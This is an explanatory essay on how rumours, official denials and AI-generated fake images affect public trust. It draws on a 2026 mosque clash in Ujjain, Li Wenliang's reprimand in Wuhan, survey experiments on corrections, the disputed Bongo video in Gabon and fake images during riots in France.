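Work began at about 8:30 on Monday morning. The city's Qazi, a senior Muslim cleric, had accepted the road plan in a video and asked people to stay at home. But a group of women blocked a road about 5 km from the centre, and men gathered in a lane 100 metres from the mosque. When police tried to disperse the men at about 9:30, people threw stones from the narrow lanes, and police used tear gas and batons. At about 10:30, people began posting messages in mosque WhatsApp groups asking others to come. A larger crowd had formed by noon, and there was a second clash.

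### What the police say about the posts

The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) gives the police account of 29 September, and in its headline blames AI pictures and videos for the tension in Ujjain. Police said people had spread AI-made images and videos, and posts falsely claiming that the administration was going to demolish the whole mosque. Some posts compared the work to the destruction of the Babri Masjid, a mosque in Ayodhya that a Hindu crowd tore down in 1992, setting off riots that killed about 2,000 people. Others urged people to go to the mosque and stop the work.

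Nai Dunia's *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026), or "Unrest spread by rumours in Ujjain", gave more detail that evening. One man had posted an Instagram video on Monday morning saying that police had arrived with an excavator and that everyone should hurry to the mosque. Police said fabricated AI content had appeared on the accounts of two others. Two more men had called for people to gather, one on 27 September and the other at two in the morning.

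Police opened a case against four young men who call themselves influencers. The charges include promoting enmity between groups, insulting religious beliefs and spreading false information to create enmity. By 1 October, according to Nai Dunia's *शाही मस्जिद* (2026), police had also got more than 100 Instagram and Facebook accounts and pages blocked.

The counts changed from day to day, and some conflict. *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive; 10 Booked, 2,500 Police Deployed* (Mehta, 2026) gives the highest early figure for injuries. "Booked" in the title means police named someone as a suspect in a case.

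| Date of report | Source | Suspects and arrests | Police injured | Police deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | The New Indian Express | 7 booked, 15 detained | 1 | About 2,500 |
| 28 September | Mehta | 10 booked, including 5 influencers | 6 | About 2,500 |
| 29 September | Free Press Journal | 3 detained, then released | Not given | About 1,000 |
| 29 September | Nai Dunia | More than 30 booked, plus 4 over posts; 15 in custody | Not given | Not given |
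| 1 October | Nai Dunia | 34 booked, 24 arrested | Not given | About 2,500 |

None of these figures includes injured protesters.

### Testing the police account

The best evidence for the police account is the change overnight. Thousands of people had stood near a line of excavators without violence, and their leaders had made a deal. Five and a half hours later, people were throwing stones. False posts may have caused the change, but so may the start of the demolition, anger about the deal, or the attempt to clear the men from the lane.

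The reported timing leaves the cause unclear. If Free Press Journal has the times right, the WhatsApp messages came an hour after the first stones were thrown, so they could not have caused the first clash, though they may have enlarged the crowd at noon. Police said only that the excavator video appeared on Monday morning. They also told Nai Dunia that the crowd grew after accurate news of the work spread at about 8 am.

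The posts that police blame were also not all false. The claim that the whole mosque would be demolished was untrue. The claim about an excavator was closer to the truth, since the city had brought several to the area the night before, though it had withdrawn them by morning. The call to gather was not a factual claim. The comparison with the Babri Masjid greatly exaggerates what was happening in Ujjain, but it expresses a fear about how the state treats mosques, and people can make it without AI.

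Protesters had objections that did not depend on any fake. They did not want to lose part of a prayer hall. Work started while their side's appeals were still before the High Court, which disposed of them later that day because of the overnight deal. Some protesters also did not accept the deal. The state leader of AIMIM, a party with mainly Muslim support, alleged in a video that people had traded away the mosque to protect their own business. He offered no proof, but the settlement did promise replacement shops for those in the path of the road. In the same video, he warned that there would soon be a confrontation. Police had detained him on Monday.

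Women who gathered at the site later on Monday demanded that the work stop altogether. On 4 October, another Hindi newspaper, Amar Ujala (2026), reported that Arif Masood, an opposition legislator, had questioned the police action and asked officers to base arrests only on CCTV footage.

He also wanted an impartial inquiry into an accident at the mosque. On 1 October, part of a 120-foot minaret fell onto the building as workers dismantled it. The head of the district administration said nobody had intended any damage, and asked people to ignore rumours. Batta describes the damage as minor. But it was a real example of what some people had feared, that the work would harm more of the mosque than the city had promised.

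### Why officials may prefer this explanation

Blaming a false story can distract from what officials did. In Ujjain, they sent excavators to a tense site at midnight and let work begin a few hours after a deal that many residents may not have heard about. About 2,500 police officers then failed to prevent a clash that their chief said they had anticipated. The next morning, Nai Dunia asked in a headline whether this was an intelligence failure or a planned provocation, which would reflect much less badly on the police.

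It also helps justify control over information. The authorities got accounts blocked and barred the media from the area around the mosque after 10 am on Tuesday. The media ban made it harder for journalists to check the rumours officials were warning people about.

The Indian government had a similar interest in 2018, when it told WhatsApp that it could not "evade accountability and responsibility" for messages that led to violence. The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun replied in *On WhatsApp, Rumours, and Lynchings* (2019) that focusing on the app distracted from the state's own duty to prevent mob violence and punish those responsible. Arun's criticism is fair, but the kidnapping messages were still false and people acted on them. The police in Ujjain may likewise be right about the posts, even if they gain from saying so.

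### Evidence that could settle it

The most useful evidence would be the images, with the time each one appeared and the number of people in Ujjain who saw it before 9:30. Independent experts could check whether an AI made the images. Meta should have the viewing figures for Facebook and Instagram.

Police have the phones of people they arrested, which could show whether those people had seen the images before they set out. That alone would not show that the images caused the violence, because people who were already angry may have been more likely to look at such posts. Investigators would also need to know how many people saw the images and stayed at home, and how many threw stones without having seen them.

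Interviews could establish what people in the crowd believed. Those who thought the whole mosque was coming down might have stayed at home if they had known the truth, while those who objected to losing even three feet of it would probably have come anyway. The police account would be stronger if any of the 12 religious sites that the city had already removed was similarly important to local people and came down peacefully, without false posts.

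On 1 October, police were still trying to find out who had made the material and who had passed it on. No such evidence appears to have been published by early December.

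## China: what happens when an official denial turns out to be false

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told a WeChat group of his medical school classmates that seven people linked to a local seafood market had SARS, a lung disease that killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. He added that doctors had confirmed a coronavirus and were still identifying its type. He warned his classmates to protect themselves and their families, and his messages soon spread across the internet.

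Caixin's *Reprimand of Whistleblower Doctor ‘Inappropriate,’ Investigator Says* (2020) gives the official timeline of what followed. On 31 December, managers at Li's hospital asked him to confess to spreading the messages. On 3 January, police questioned him for an hour and a half, criticised him for rumour-mongering and had him sign a reprimand. *Wuhan Police's Reprimand of Coronavirus Whistleblower Dr. Li Wenliang*, from the campaign group Human Rights in China, translates the document. In it, police accused him of making "untrue statements" about the seven cases and asked whether he would stop, and he wrote "Yes". Police also announced that they had dealt with eight people for posting false information.

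Li caught the new disease, COVID-19, from a patient and died on 7 February, aged 34. More than 230 of the hospital's 4,000 medical staff also caught it, the highest rate of any hospital in Wuhan. Caixin attributes this partly to officials restricting information.

The police were right that the illness was not SARS, but it came from a new and closely related virus. Anyone who believed Li would have taken sensible precautions, while anyone who believed the police would have seen no reason to worry. When a rumour gets a detail wrong but is right about what matters, an official who denies that detail can mislead people more than the rumour does.

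Li's death caused public grief and anger. In March, national investigators called the reprimand inappropriate, the Wuhan police apologised to his family, and two officers were punished. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) reports that on the same day, in an interview published by the state news agency Xinhua, the investigators blamed "hostile forces" for presenting Li as an opponent of the system. This is close to a conspiracy theory, since they blamed unnamed enemies for exploiting anger that had an obvious cause.

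### What a false denial costs

The Wuhan case cannot show how much the denial itself reduced trust, because people were also reacting to an epidemic and a lockdown. Chengli Wang and Haifeng Huang tested the effect of a false denial in a survey experiment in China, *When "Fake News" Becomes Real* (2021), using a much less frightening subject, the rules for registering cars. According to Big Think's *Do people trust governments less when ‘fake news’ proves real?*, one group read a rumour about the rules, a second read the government's denial, and a third learned that the government had denied a rumour that was true.

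At first, people who read the denial believed the rumour less than those who saw only the rumour. But people who learned that the rumour had been confirmed believed it more and the denial less, and were slightly less satisfied with how the government handled car registration.

Three weeks later, the researchers showed a rumour followed by a denial to the people who had seen the earlier denial exposed as false, and to a group of new participants. The first group was much less likely than the new participants to believe the denial, and was also less satisfied with the government.

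A government that denies a true story may therefore gain some time, but it makes its next denial less credible, even if that one is true. The follow-up is weaker evidence than the first survey, because people who return may differ from new recruits. Wang and Huang also expected the loss of credibility to be greatest when the new denial resembled the old one. A false denial about car registration may not make people doubt a warning about a disease.

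Having a false claim exposed doesn't always leave a government worse off. In *Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*, Xiang and Neo (2024) studied exaggerated good news in an experiment with 2,186 people in China. Some participants read official figures on economic growth or Beijing's air pollution. Others read the same figures followed by a correction from reputable researchers, and a control group read only neutral information.

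The growth figure raised support for the government by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the pollution figure raised it by 9.6. After the correction, participants rated official figures about 4 points less truthful, but support was still higher than in the control group, by 4.1 points for the growth figure and 7.0 for the pollution figure. Among participants who were not Communist Party members, the remaining gain from the growth figure could have been due to chance. Some participants may also have overstated their support out of caution.

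The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. People can keep supporting a government while becoming less willing to believe what it tells them. Xiang and Neo also asked their questions immediately after the correction and did not test whether people believed the government's next announcement. An inflated growth figure harms readers less obviously than a denial that leaves them unprepared for a policy or a disease.

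Officials who do not yet know the truth can limit a later loss of trust by saying so. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, about 330 people read a government representative's announcement about COVID-19 vaccines, which either sounded certain or admitted uncertainty. Both groups trusted the representative equally at first. After they read conflicting information, trust fell in both groups, but ended about a third of a standard deviation lower among those who read the confident version.

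### Rebutting stories that are false

Honest denials have limits too. In *A War of (Mis)Information*, Huang (2017) tested real rumours on Chinese internet users. One rumour, which followed a high-speed train crash in Wenzhou, claimed that a foreign victim's family had received 30 million euros, while each Chinese family got 915,000 yuan (about $145,000). The government replied that it had treated all the victims equally.

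The rumour made people more likely to think that the government favoured foreigners. The rebuttal reduced belief in the 30 million euro claim but did not convince people that the government treated foreigners and Chinese citizens equally. Huang writes in Good Authority that a rumour often serves as a warning about a wider problem. Readers who stop believing the rumour can still believe in the problem, and they may have other evidence for it. He mentions a father who spent five years in jail after asking for more compensation for a daughter harmed by contaminated milk. A court later declared him innocent.

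The rebuttals that did restore trust either gave detailed, vivid proof that the rumour was wrong or came from a well-known person whom the public saw as independent, such as an outspoken critic of the government. Both are hard to arrange, because conclusive proof often doesn't exist and a critic who regularly defends the government will stop seeming independent.

Huang ran the two experiments in 2012 with 631 and 799 people. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, nearly four in five participants were in their twenties, compared with 30% of Chinese internet users, and they were far better educated. They may have been unusually willing to question the government or good at judging evidence.

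Rebuttals may also stop people from passing on a story they still believe. In *Wedging and Chilling*, Zhang and Gao (2025) examined 26,948 posts and comments on the Chinese platform Weibo about a food safety scandal at a school in Chengdu. On the morning of 17 March 2019, local investigators announced that the claims were false. Zhang and Gao compared messages from just before and just after the announcement, scoring each from 0 to 4 for attempts to spread the story, such as reposting it or adding a hashtag.

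The average score fell by 0.062, or almost half, while opinions about the facts and the government did not measurably change. Zhang and Gao suggest that critics saw the authorities take a position, assumed others had accepted it, and became more cautious. This resembles Kuran's preference falsification, in which people hide their discontent. An official who sees fewer angry posts after a denial may wrongly conclude that the denial persuaded people.

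The evidence that critics in particular were cautious is weak. The drop was statistically significant only for critics, but the estimated drop for everyone else was larger (0.094, compared with 0.052) and much less precise. Zhang and Gao also inferred people's beliefs from their posts. If critics were afraid to pass on the story, some may also have been afraid to say what they thought of it.

### Can a correction strengthen a rumour?

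To rebut a story, officials usually have to repeat it, and repetition can make a claim seem familiar and therefore more believable. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested this in the United States in 2010, using a claim by opponents of President Obama's health care law that sick people would have to go before "death panels" to get treatment. Cooperman's *How to Handle Rumors* summarises his two experiments. These are the results of the first, for the 876 participants who were paying attention.

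| What people read | Rejected the rumour | Accepted it | Not sure | Supported the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 12% | 31% | 51% |
| Rumour only | 46% | 17% | 36% | 42% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 60% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| The same, plus a Republican's rebuttal | 69% | 15% | 16% | 48% |
| The same, plus a Democrat's rebuttal | 60% | 17% | 24% | 37% |

The Republican senator did best, probably because his party benefited from the rumour and he had no obvious reason to deny it. Huang's independent critics had the same advantage in China. But a week later, the share of people rejecting the rumour in the group given the senator's denial had fallen by 10 percentage points, and the group no longer differed significantly from the others.

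In the second experiment, Berinsky asked some people questions that made them read the rumour again, and asked others an unrelated question. Among people who had seen no correction, rereading the rumour made them less likely to reject it (42%, compared with 54% of those asked the unrelated question). Among people who had seen a correction, the figures were 58% and 62%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a sample of 342. People who reread the rumour and saw a correction still rejected it more often than people who saw no correction.

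Cooperman concludes that rebutting a rumour can backfire and that non-partisan corrections do not work. The table gives little support for this, since more people rejected the rumour after each of the three corrections than after the rumour alone. The Democrat's rebuttal seems to have lowered support for the law from 42% to 37%, but Cooperman does not list that difference as statistically significant.

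Later research has mostly failed to find a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens belief in the false claim. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 Americans, and none had this effect. In *Debriefing works*, people read invented news stories in an experiment and then learned that the stories were fake. When they saw the same stories again, they rated them slightly less truthful than fake stories they had never seen (18.9 compared with 22.1). Officials therefore have little reason to avoid a correction for fear of repeating the rumour, and more reason to worry about how soon the correction's effect will fade and whether people trust them.

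### When a denial should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows why the same denial can reassure one person and alarm another. What matters is how often the listener thinks officials deny true stories compared with false ones. If p is the listener's starting belief that the story is true, a the chance that officials would deny it if it were true, and b the chance that they would deny it if it were false, then:

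belief after a denial = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If 300 of 1,000 stories are true, a listener should start by giving any one of them a 30% chance of being true. If officials deny 50% of the true stories and 90% of the false ones, they deny 150 true stories and 630 false ones, or 780 in total. A listener who hears a denial should therefore lower the chance that the story is true to 150 in 780, or about 19%. The table compares this listener with two who trust officials less.

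| What the listener assumes | True stories denied | False stories denied | Belief after a denial | Belief if officials say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials are fairly honest | 50% | 90% | 19% | 68% |
| Officials deny nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Officials deny mainly what they need to hide | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |

The second listener learns nothing from a denial, while the third takes it as evidence that the story is true. The third listener's reaction can be reasonable, because officials ignore many silly rumours and someone may wonder why they bothered to deny this one.

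The last column shows that silence can harm officials with a good reputation. If people expect them to deny false stories promptly, saying nothing looks like confirmation, unless people know of another reason for it, such as the contempt law that restricted officials after the Southport attack. People would also learn little from silence about a political rumour if they knew that officials chose to refute rumours without political implications, as Chi (2021) found the Chinese government did early in the COVID-19 outbreak.

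The same arithmetic can explain Wang and Huang's follow-up. Suppose a listener thinks officials are equally likely to be careful, denying only 10% of true stories, or careless, denying 90%. The listener then expects them to deny 50% of true stories, as in the first row of the table. Now one denial turns out to be false. Careless officials are nine times as likely as careful ones to have issued it, so the listener becomes 90% sure that these officials are careless and expects them to deny 82% of true stories. The next denial lowers belief in a story from 30% only to 28%, which means that one exposed falsehood has removed more than four fifths of the denial's effect.

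Many people fall somewhere between trust and suspicion. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models them as using a weighted average of what the source's reports are supposed to mean and what they suspect the reports mean. If someone puts a weight of τ (tau) on the first row of the table and the rest on the third, a denial lowers their belief only when τ is above 3/7, or about 43%, and raises it when τ is below that. So two neighbours whose trust in officials differs only slightly could react to the same denial in opposite ways.

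### How a conspiracy theory absorbs denials

A conspiracy theory usually predicts that the people accused will deny it, so a denial alone is weak evidence against it. The theory can often explain away other evidence too. In the first section's example, a resident dismissed a clean test of the town's tap water by saying the laboratory had been bribed.

By Bayes' rule, a clean test result should make the resident less sure that the water is poisoned, even if a bribe could explain the result. Suppose the resident is 30% sure that the water is poisoned, and sees a one in five chance that the council would have bribed the laboratory to hide it. Out of 1,000 such towns, 300 would have poisoned water, and 60 of those would get a clean result because of a bribe. The other 700 would get an honest clean result. The resident's belief should fall to 60 in 760, or about 8%. If a second laboratory also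 finds nothing, and would have been just as hard to bribe, belief should fall below 2%.

However, anyone who still believes the water is poisoned must now also believe that the council bribed the laboratory. An ordinary rumour can turn into a conspiracy theory this way without anyone inventing one. The evidence persuades most people, except those who thought bribery likely from the start. No number of clean tests will persuade someone who is certain that the council would bribe every laboratory in the country.

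The philosopher Brian Keeley drew a similar conclusion in *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999). As evidence against a conspiracy theory accumulates, its supporters have to include more people in the plot, such as scientists, journalists and judges. Eventually they have to distrust nearly every source of public knowledge. Keeley thinks this distrust makes such a theory unreasonable, but he does not think believing in a conspiracy is unreasonable in itself.

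Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) presents a mathematical model of people who share evidence on several questions but trust it less when it comes from someone who disagrees with them. If they distrust a source enough, its evidence moves their beliefs in the opposite direction, as in the third row of the table. In the model, the population can then split into groups that disagree on every question, even when the questions are unrelated. The experiments on corrections suggest that people's beliefs move away from the evidence less often than the model assumes.

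### A proposal for secret infiltration

In *Conspiracy Theories: Causes and Cures* (2009), the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule proposed that a government could hide its role when speaking to believers who distrust officials. They considered only theories that are both false and harmful. They attributed most belief in these theories to what the political scientist Russell Hardin called a "crippled epistemology", rather than to mental illness. These believers know very little about the subject and have learned it from a few unreliable sources. People who doubt the theory leave the group, and those who stay hear only one another.

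Sunstein and Vermeule mainly recommended "cognitive infiltration", in which government agents or their allies would enter online forums, social networks or even meetings and raise doubts about a theory's facts and logic. Some would do this openly and others anonymously. They also thought that governments should rebut many theories rather than just a few, because answering only one makes it look serious. They suggested supplying information to independent experts, but recognised that experts lose credibility if the government appears to control them.

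In 2010, when Sunstein was working in the White House, the journalist Glenn Greenwald attacked the proposal as covert propaganda. In *Is Infiltration of "Extremist Groups" Justified?* (2010), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argued that it conflicts with the values of an open society and that its case against the theories is unsound. Sunstein and Vermeule had assumed a government with good intentions, but the groups exist because their members doubt the government's intentions. The proposal also had a bad precedent in COINTELPRO, a programme in which the FBI secretly infiltrated and disrupted American political groups, including civil rights organisations, from 1956 to 1971.

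The plan could also backfire, because officials who secretly joined a group to persuade its members that officials were not secretly working against them would confirm the members' suspicion. Sunstein and Vermeule admitted that discovery might strengthen the theory, and that members might then suspect any genuine doubter of working for the government. That would discredit the people most able to change the group's mind. Anonymous agents would also deceive people, as a swarm's fake accounts do. The chatbots that reduced belief in conspiracy theories did not need to pose as fellow believers.

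### How long a secret can last

A different reply to conspiracy theories is that too many people would have to keep quiet. The physicist David Grimes tried to calculate how long a large secret could last in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). If N people know a secret and each has a small chance p of exposing it in a given year, by intention or by accident, the chance that it comes out within t years is:

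1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and a scandal over flawed forensic evidence at the FBI. He used the lowest estimate, about four in a million per person per year, to give the conspirators the best chance of staying hidden. At that rate, a Moon landing hoax involving all of NASA's roughly 411,000 workers at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. A plot could have at most about 2,500 members to keep the risk of exposure below 5% for five years, and at most 125 to keep it below 5% for a century.

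Critics object that all three of his examples are secrets that leaked. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so the true leak rate could be much lower. The results also depend heavily on how many people need to know. If only one in a thousand of NASA's workers had to know about a hoax, the same formula predicts exposure after nearly 1,800 years instead of 3.7. The calculation is useful against theories that require whole professions to lie, but is little help in judging whether a few dozen officials could keep a cover-up secret.

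In the formula, a secret also ends at the first leak. In Wuhan, two internal health warnings appeared online on the day officials issued them, and Li's messages followed a day later. The police still called the story false. A leak ends a cover-up only if enough people believe it, and an official denial can keep them from believing it for weeks.

The Tuskegee study shows how long the effects of a real cover-up can last. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Alabama without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker found that after the Tuskegee study became public, older Black men trusted doctors less and saw them less often. They estimate that this reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years.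 Those who stayed away had good reason to be suspicious, but many missed care that would have helped them.

A record like this justifies moving from the first row of the table to the second, where a denial proves nothing and people look for other evidence. It does not by itself justify moving to the third, which would require a reason to think that officials deny true stories more often than false ones. A government that lies to protect itself will usually deny false accusations too.

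## Gabon in 2019 and France in 2026: when people cannot tell whether a video is real

On 24 October 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, went into hospital in Saudi Arabia, where he was attending an investment conference. His family had ruled the central African country since 1967. Four days later his spokesman said that he had severe fatigue and that doctors had told him to rest. In November the presidency mentioned bleeding but gave no diagnosis. Bongo then moved to Morocco for more treatment. The vice-president did not say publicly that Bongo had had a stroke until December.

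Meanwhile, rumours spread that Bongo was dead or that a double had taken his place. People had some reason to distrust official statements about a president's health. In June 2009 the government had denied French reports that Bongo's father and predecessor, Omar Bongo, was dead, then announced his death the next day.

On 31 December the presidency released a New Year address of about two minutes that Bongo had recorded in Morocco. It was meant to reassure people, but many thought he looked wrong. His right arm hardly moved, he seldom blinked and his face was stiff. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against him, said the video was a deepfake.

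### What the soldiers said

Before dawn on 7 January 2019, a small group of soldiers seized the state radio station in Libreville, the capital. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, read a statement saying that the New Year address had "reinforced doubts about the president's ability" to do his job. He promised to restore democracy and pursue those who had killed young people after the 2016 election, which Bongo had officially won by fewer than 6,000 votes. He called on people to take to the streets.

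According to Reuters, about 300 people came out to support the soldiers, and loyal troops dispersed them with tear gas. Security forces retook the station within hours, killed two of the plotters and arrested Ondo Obiang.

Ondo Obiang's statement did not call the video fake, although journalists have often said that a suspected deepfake helped to cause the coup attempt. He complained that the president seemed unfit to govern, which makes more sense if the man in the video really was Bongo. An undisputed video of a visibly ill president could have given the soldiers the same argument.

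The forensic evidence also suggests that the video was genuine. In March 2019 Hany Farid, an expert on detecting faked images, told the magazine Mother Jones that something looked wrong, because Bongo's speech and appearance did not match earlier videos. He did not reach a firm conclusion. Later analyses, including tests that the Washington Post reported in 2020, found no sign of manipulation. Such tests cannot rule out a skilful fake, but a stroke would explain his stiff face and still arm. Bongo later appeared in public, still showing the effects of his illness, and remained president until a different group of soldiers overthrew him in August 2023.

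The video was probably one of several possible triggers. The soldiers mentioned it and acted a week after its release, so it may have affected their timing. But they also had grievances dating back to 2016, and the president had been out of the country for more than two months. If he had released no video, his silence might have been just as effective a trigger. There is even less evidence that the deepfake claim caused the attempt, since nobody has shown that the soldiers believed it.

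### Real riots and fake pictures in France

People in Gabon had one strange video and very little other information, whereas people in France in October 2026 had a great deal of footage, both real and fake. Students in France had been protesting about conditions in schools, and other people about the cost of living. On 17 October the protests turned into riots in Paris and other cities. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that collects reports from the main news agencies, notes that Reuters documented clashes and fires, while Le Monde described livestreamed violence and looting. Footage of people throwing stones at police vehicles drew millions of views. Two days after the riots began, the prime minister announced partial curfews in some areas.

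The best-known fake image showed an elderly couple standing in their underwear near masked rioters. The story came before the image. At about 8:54 pm on 17 October, Dominique Rizet, a police and justice commentator on the news channel BFMTV, said on air that robbers had left a couple in their eighties almost naked on the Place de la République in Paris. According to Maldita.es' *No, esta imagen de una pareja de ancianos semidesnudos* (2026), he later told the newspaper Libération that a police source had sent him the story at 8:47 pm, while he was on air, but he did not confirm it when asked. Police unions and public figures passed it on, and within two hours it was the most discussed subject on X, according to Leduc's *Rumeur ou drame avéré* (2026).

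The website Infos-Israel.news published a picture of the scene the same day. Its director told the BBC that her team had made it with ChatGPT. The original post was flagged as AI content, but other people reposted the picture without saying so, according to Summers's fact-check for the Australian Associated Press (AAP), *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*. The original caption placed the couple near the presidential palace, in a different part of Paris from the square Rizet had named. By 19 October one post with a picture of the couple had more than 3 million views, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026). Far-right accounts added unsupported claims about the couple's religion and who had attacked them.

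The picture is certainly fake, but nobody has confirmed whether the attack happened. The Paris prosecutor's office said on 19 October that it had no information to support the story, and Leduc reports that the emergency services had received no call to help such a couple on the square. This makes the story doubtful but does not disprove it, since victims do not always report a crime.

Fact-checkers found many other misleading images. The examples below come from Summers, Full Fact's *Viral imagery of Pink Panther protester in France is AI-generated* (2026) and a second AAP fact-check, Lee and Summers's *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*.

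| What people thought they were seeing | What it was |
|---|---|
| A protester dressed as the Pink Panther | AI images and videos, some reusing old protest photos |
| Migrants hanging flags from the Eiffel Tower | AI video, with more than 6 million views on X |
| Paris on fire, seen from the air | AI image |
| Looters emptying a French sports shop | Real video from Los Angeles, November 2023 |
| People selling looted goods in the street | Real video from Madrid, posted five days before the riots |

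The last two examples needed only a false caption, not AI. *Fake et intox record ont cherché à ternir les manifs en France* (Zaki, 2026) also mentions footage from Albania and reports that the French television channel CNews was the main outlet spreading the false material. *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées* (Loupia, 2026) reports that elected officials and a police union shared AI images without checking them.

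The story about the couple could not have started the riots, because Rizet told it after they had begun. Loupia reports that popular accounts had been mixing AI images with real photographs since the middle of the month, but this does not show that the images brought anyone onto the streets. The fakes are better evidence that false pictures can change how people understand unrest, especially people abroad who cannot go and look.

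### What Macron said

Donald Trump had been blaming the riots on Muslim migrants, without evidence. In Qatar on 21 October, President Emmanuel Macron told reporters that there had been "foreign manipulation of information" after the looting. He said people had seen "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France", and that it was "completely false" that hordes of migrants and Islamists had invaded the country. The Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), notes that he did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were fake. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Krise in Frankreich* (2026), he did not see direct foreign interference in the riots themselves.

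Macron was right that such images existed. For example, Lee and Summers found no credible report of anyone hanging those flags on the Eiffel Tower that month. So his remark wasn't a false denial, and he did not say the riots themselves were invented.

Macron's claim was still hard to check. If he had the elderly couple in mind, he went further than the evidence, because fact-checkers had shown only that the picture was fake. He also combined a claim about images with a claim about who had rioted. A hundred fake pictures of migrants would not show who was in the real crowds. Investigators would need other evidence, such as arrest records, and those would cover only the people police caught.

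After President Macron said that fakes were circulating, anyone who wanted to dismiss a genuine video of police violence or looting could quote him, whether or not he intended his remark to be used that way.

### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the American legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this problem the liar's dividend. It is the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake once convincing fakes are common. The liar only needs other people to know that fakes exist. Chesney and Citron therefore warned that teaching the public about deepfakes could increase the dividend.

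John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found support for this warning in two survey experiments before the 2020 US election. Telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to think the video they watched was fake, even when it was real, and did not help them tell real political videos from fake ones.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians could benefit from such doubts. *The Liar's Dividend* (*American Political Science Review*, published online in 2024) reports their five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real political scandal through text or video. Many then saw a response that the researchers had invented for the politician.

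Some of these responses falsely called the story misinformation. They either stressed uncertainty, suggesting that it is hard to know what to believe amid so much false information, or appealed to loyalty by blaming the politician's opponents. The researchers compared these denials with other responses, including an apology and silence.

Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, and the gain was not limited to the politician's own party. Denying the story also worked better than apologising or saying nothing. But the denials had little effect when participants had watched the scandal on video. In neither case did the denials reduce general trust in the media.

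The difference between text and video is encouraging, but it may not last. These experiments took place before people could easily make convincing videos by typing a description. Participants who watched a politician say something offensive had good reason to believe it, more than a viewer has in 2026. Ternovski and colleagues' findings also suggest that people will doubt real videos if they are already thinking about deepfakes. The two studies do not conflict, because one measured whether people thought a video was real and the other whether they still supported the politician.

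People can also make the opposite mistake and keep relying on a video after learning that it is fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky reported in 2026 that warnings did not remove the influence of deepfakes in which a person seemed to confess to wrongdoing. Some participants believed the warning but still used the video when judging whether the person was guilty. Calling a video fake may therefore fail to undo the harm from a deepfake, yet still help a politician escape blame for something that happened. Schiff and colleagues' comparison of text and video needs repeating with people who are used to seeing good AI fakes.

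None of these experiments closely matches Gabon or France. In Gabon, the government wanted people to believe the video, and Moubamba, an opponent, called it fake. He may have believed this, in which case he was mistaken rather than lying. In France, Macron was objecting to a story about his country, not denying a personal scandal, and many of the videos really were fake.

### What a checkable denial needs

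The Gabonese government made a probably genuine video look suspicious by telling people so little beforehand. A polished recording with no outside witnesses was also weak evidence against a cover-up. The government could have reassured people more by explaining the stroke in October and letting independent journalists meet Bongo once he was well enough. Officials may have avoided this because it might have confirmed that he was too ill to govern.

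Secrecy was not the main problem in France. Popular AI suggests that officials who call footage fake should name the clip, give a method others can repeat, and issue a correction if they are wrong.

A hypothetical example shows why naming the clip matters. Suppose 100 videos of a riot are widely shared and ten are fake. If an official says only that ten are fake, a viewer who cannot tell which should give each video a 10% chance of being fake. In practice, the government's supporters may decide that the fakes are the videos that embarrass the police, while its opponents may pick the ones that embarrass the protesters. If the official correctly names all ten, nobody has to doubt the other 90. If the official correctly names only three, seven of the remaining 97 are still fake, or about 7%.

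The best way to check a picture or video depends on what the checker wants to show. A checker who wants to show that AI made a picture can look for a watermark or ask the person who made it. If the aim is to show that a video comes from somewhere else, it is better to identify the street where it was filmed or find an earlier copy, as fact-checkers did with the Madrid video. Neither method is enough to show that an event never happened, so someone has to ask witnesses, hospitals and police.

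Summers' fact-check of the couple's picture is a good example because it identifies the image, names the detection tools, and points to faults that readers can see for themselves, such as two robbers with only one pair of legs. It also distinguishes the fake picture from the unconfirmed attack. Visible mistakes like these will become less useful for spotting fakes as image generators improve.

A president answering questions abroad cannot be expected to list links, but his office can publish them afterwards. A correction is also in the government's interest, because the experiment on false denials in China found that people are less likely to believe a denial after an earlier one proves false. An independent body should be able to repeat the check, because officials have a reason to conclude that embarrassing footage is fake.

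### What European labels can settle

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark the images, audio and video their AI systems generate in a way that software can detect. People who use AI professionally must also disclose deepfakes. Existing systems had until 2 December to comply, so the marking duty did not yet cover many of them during the riots.

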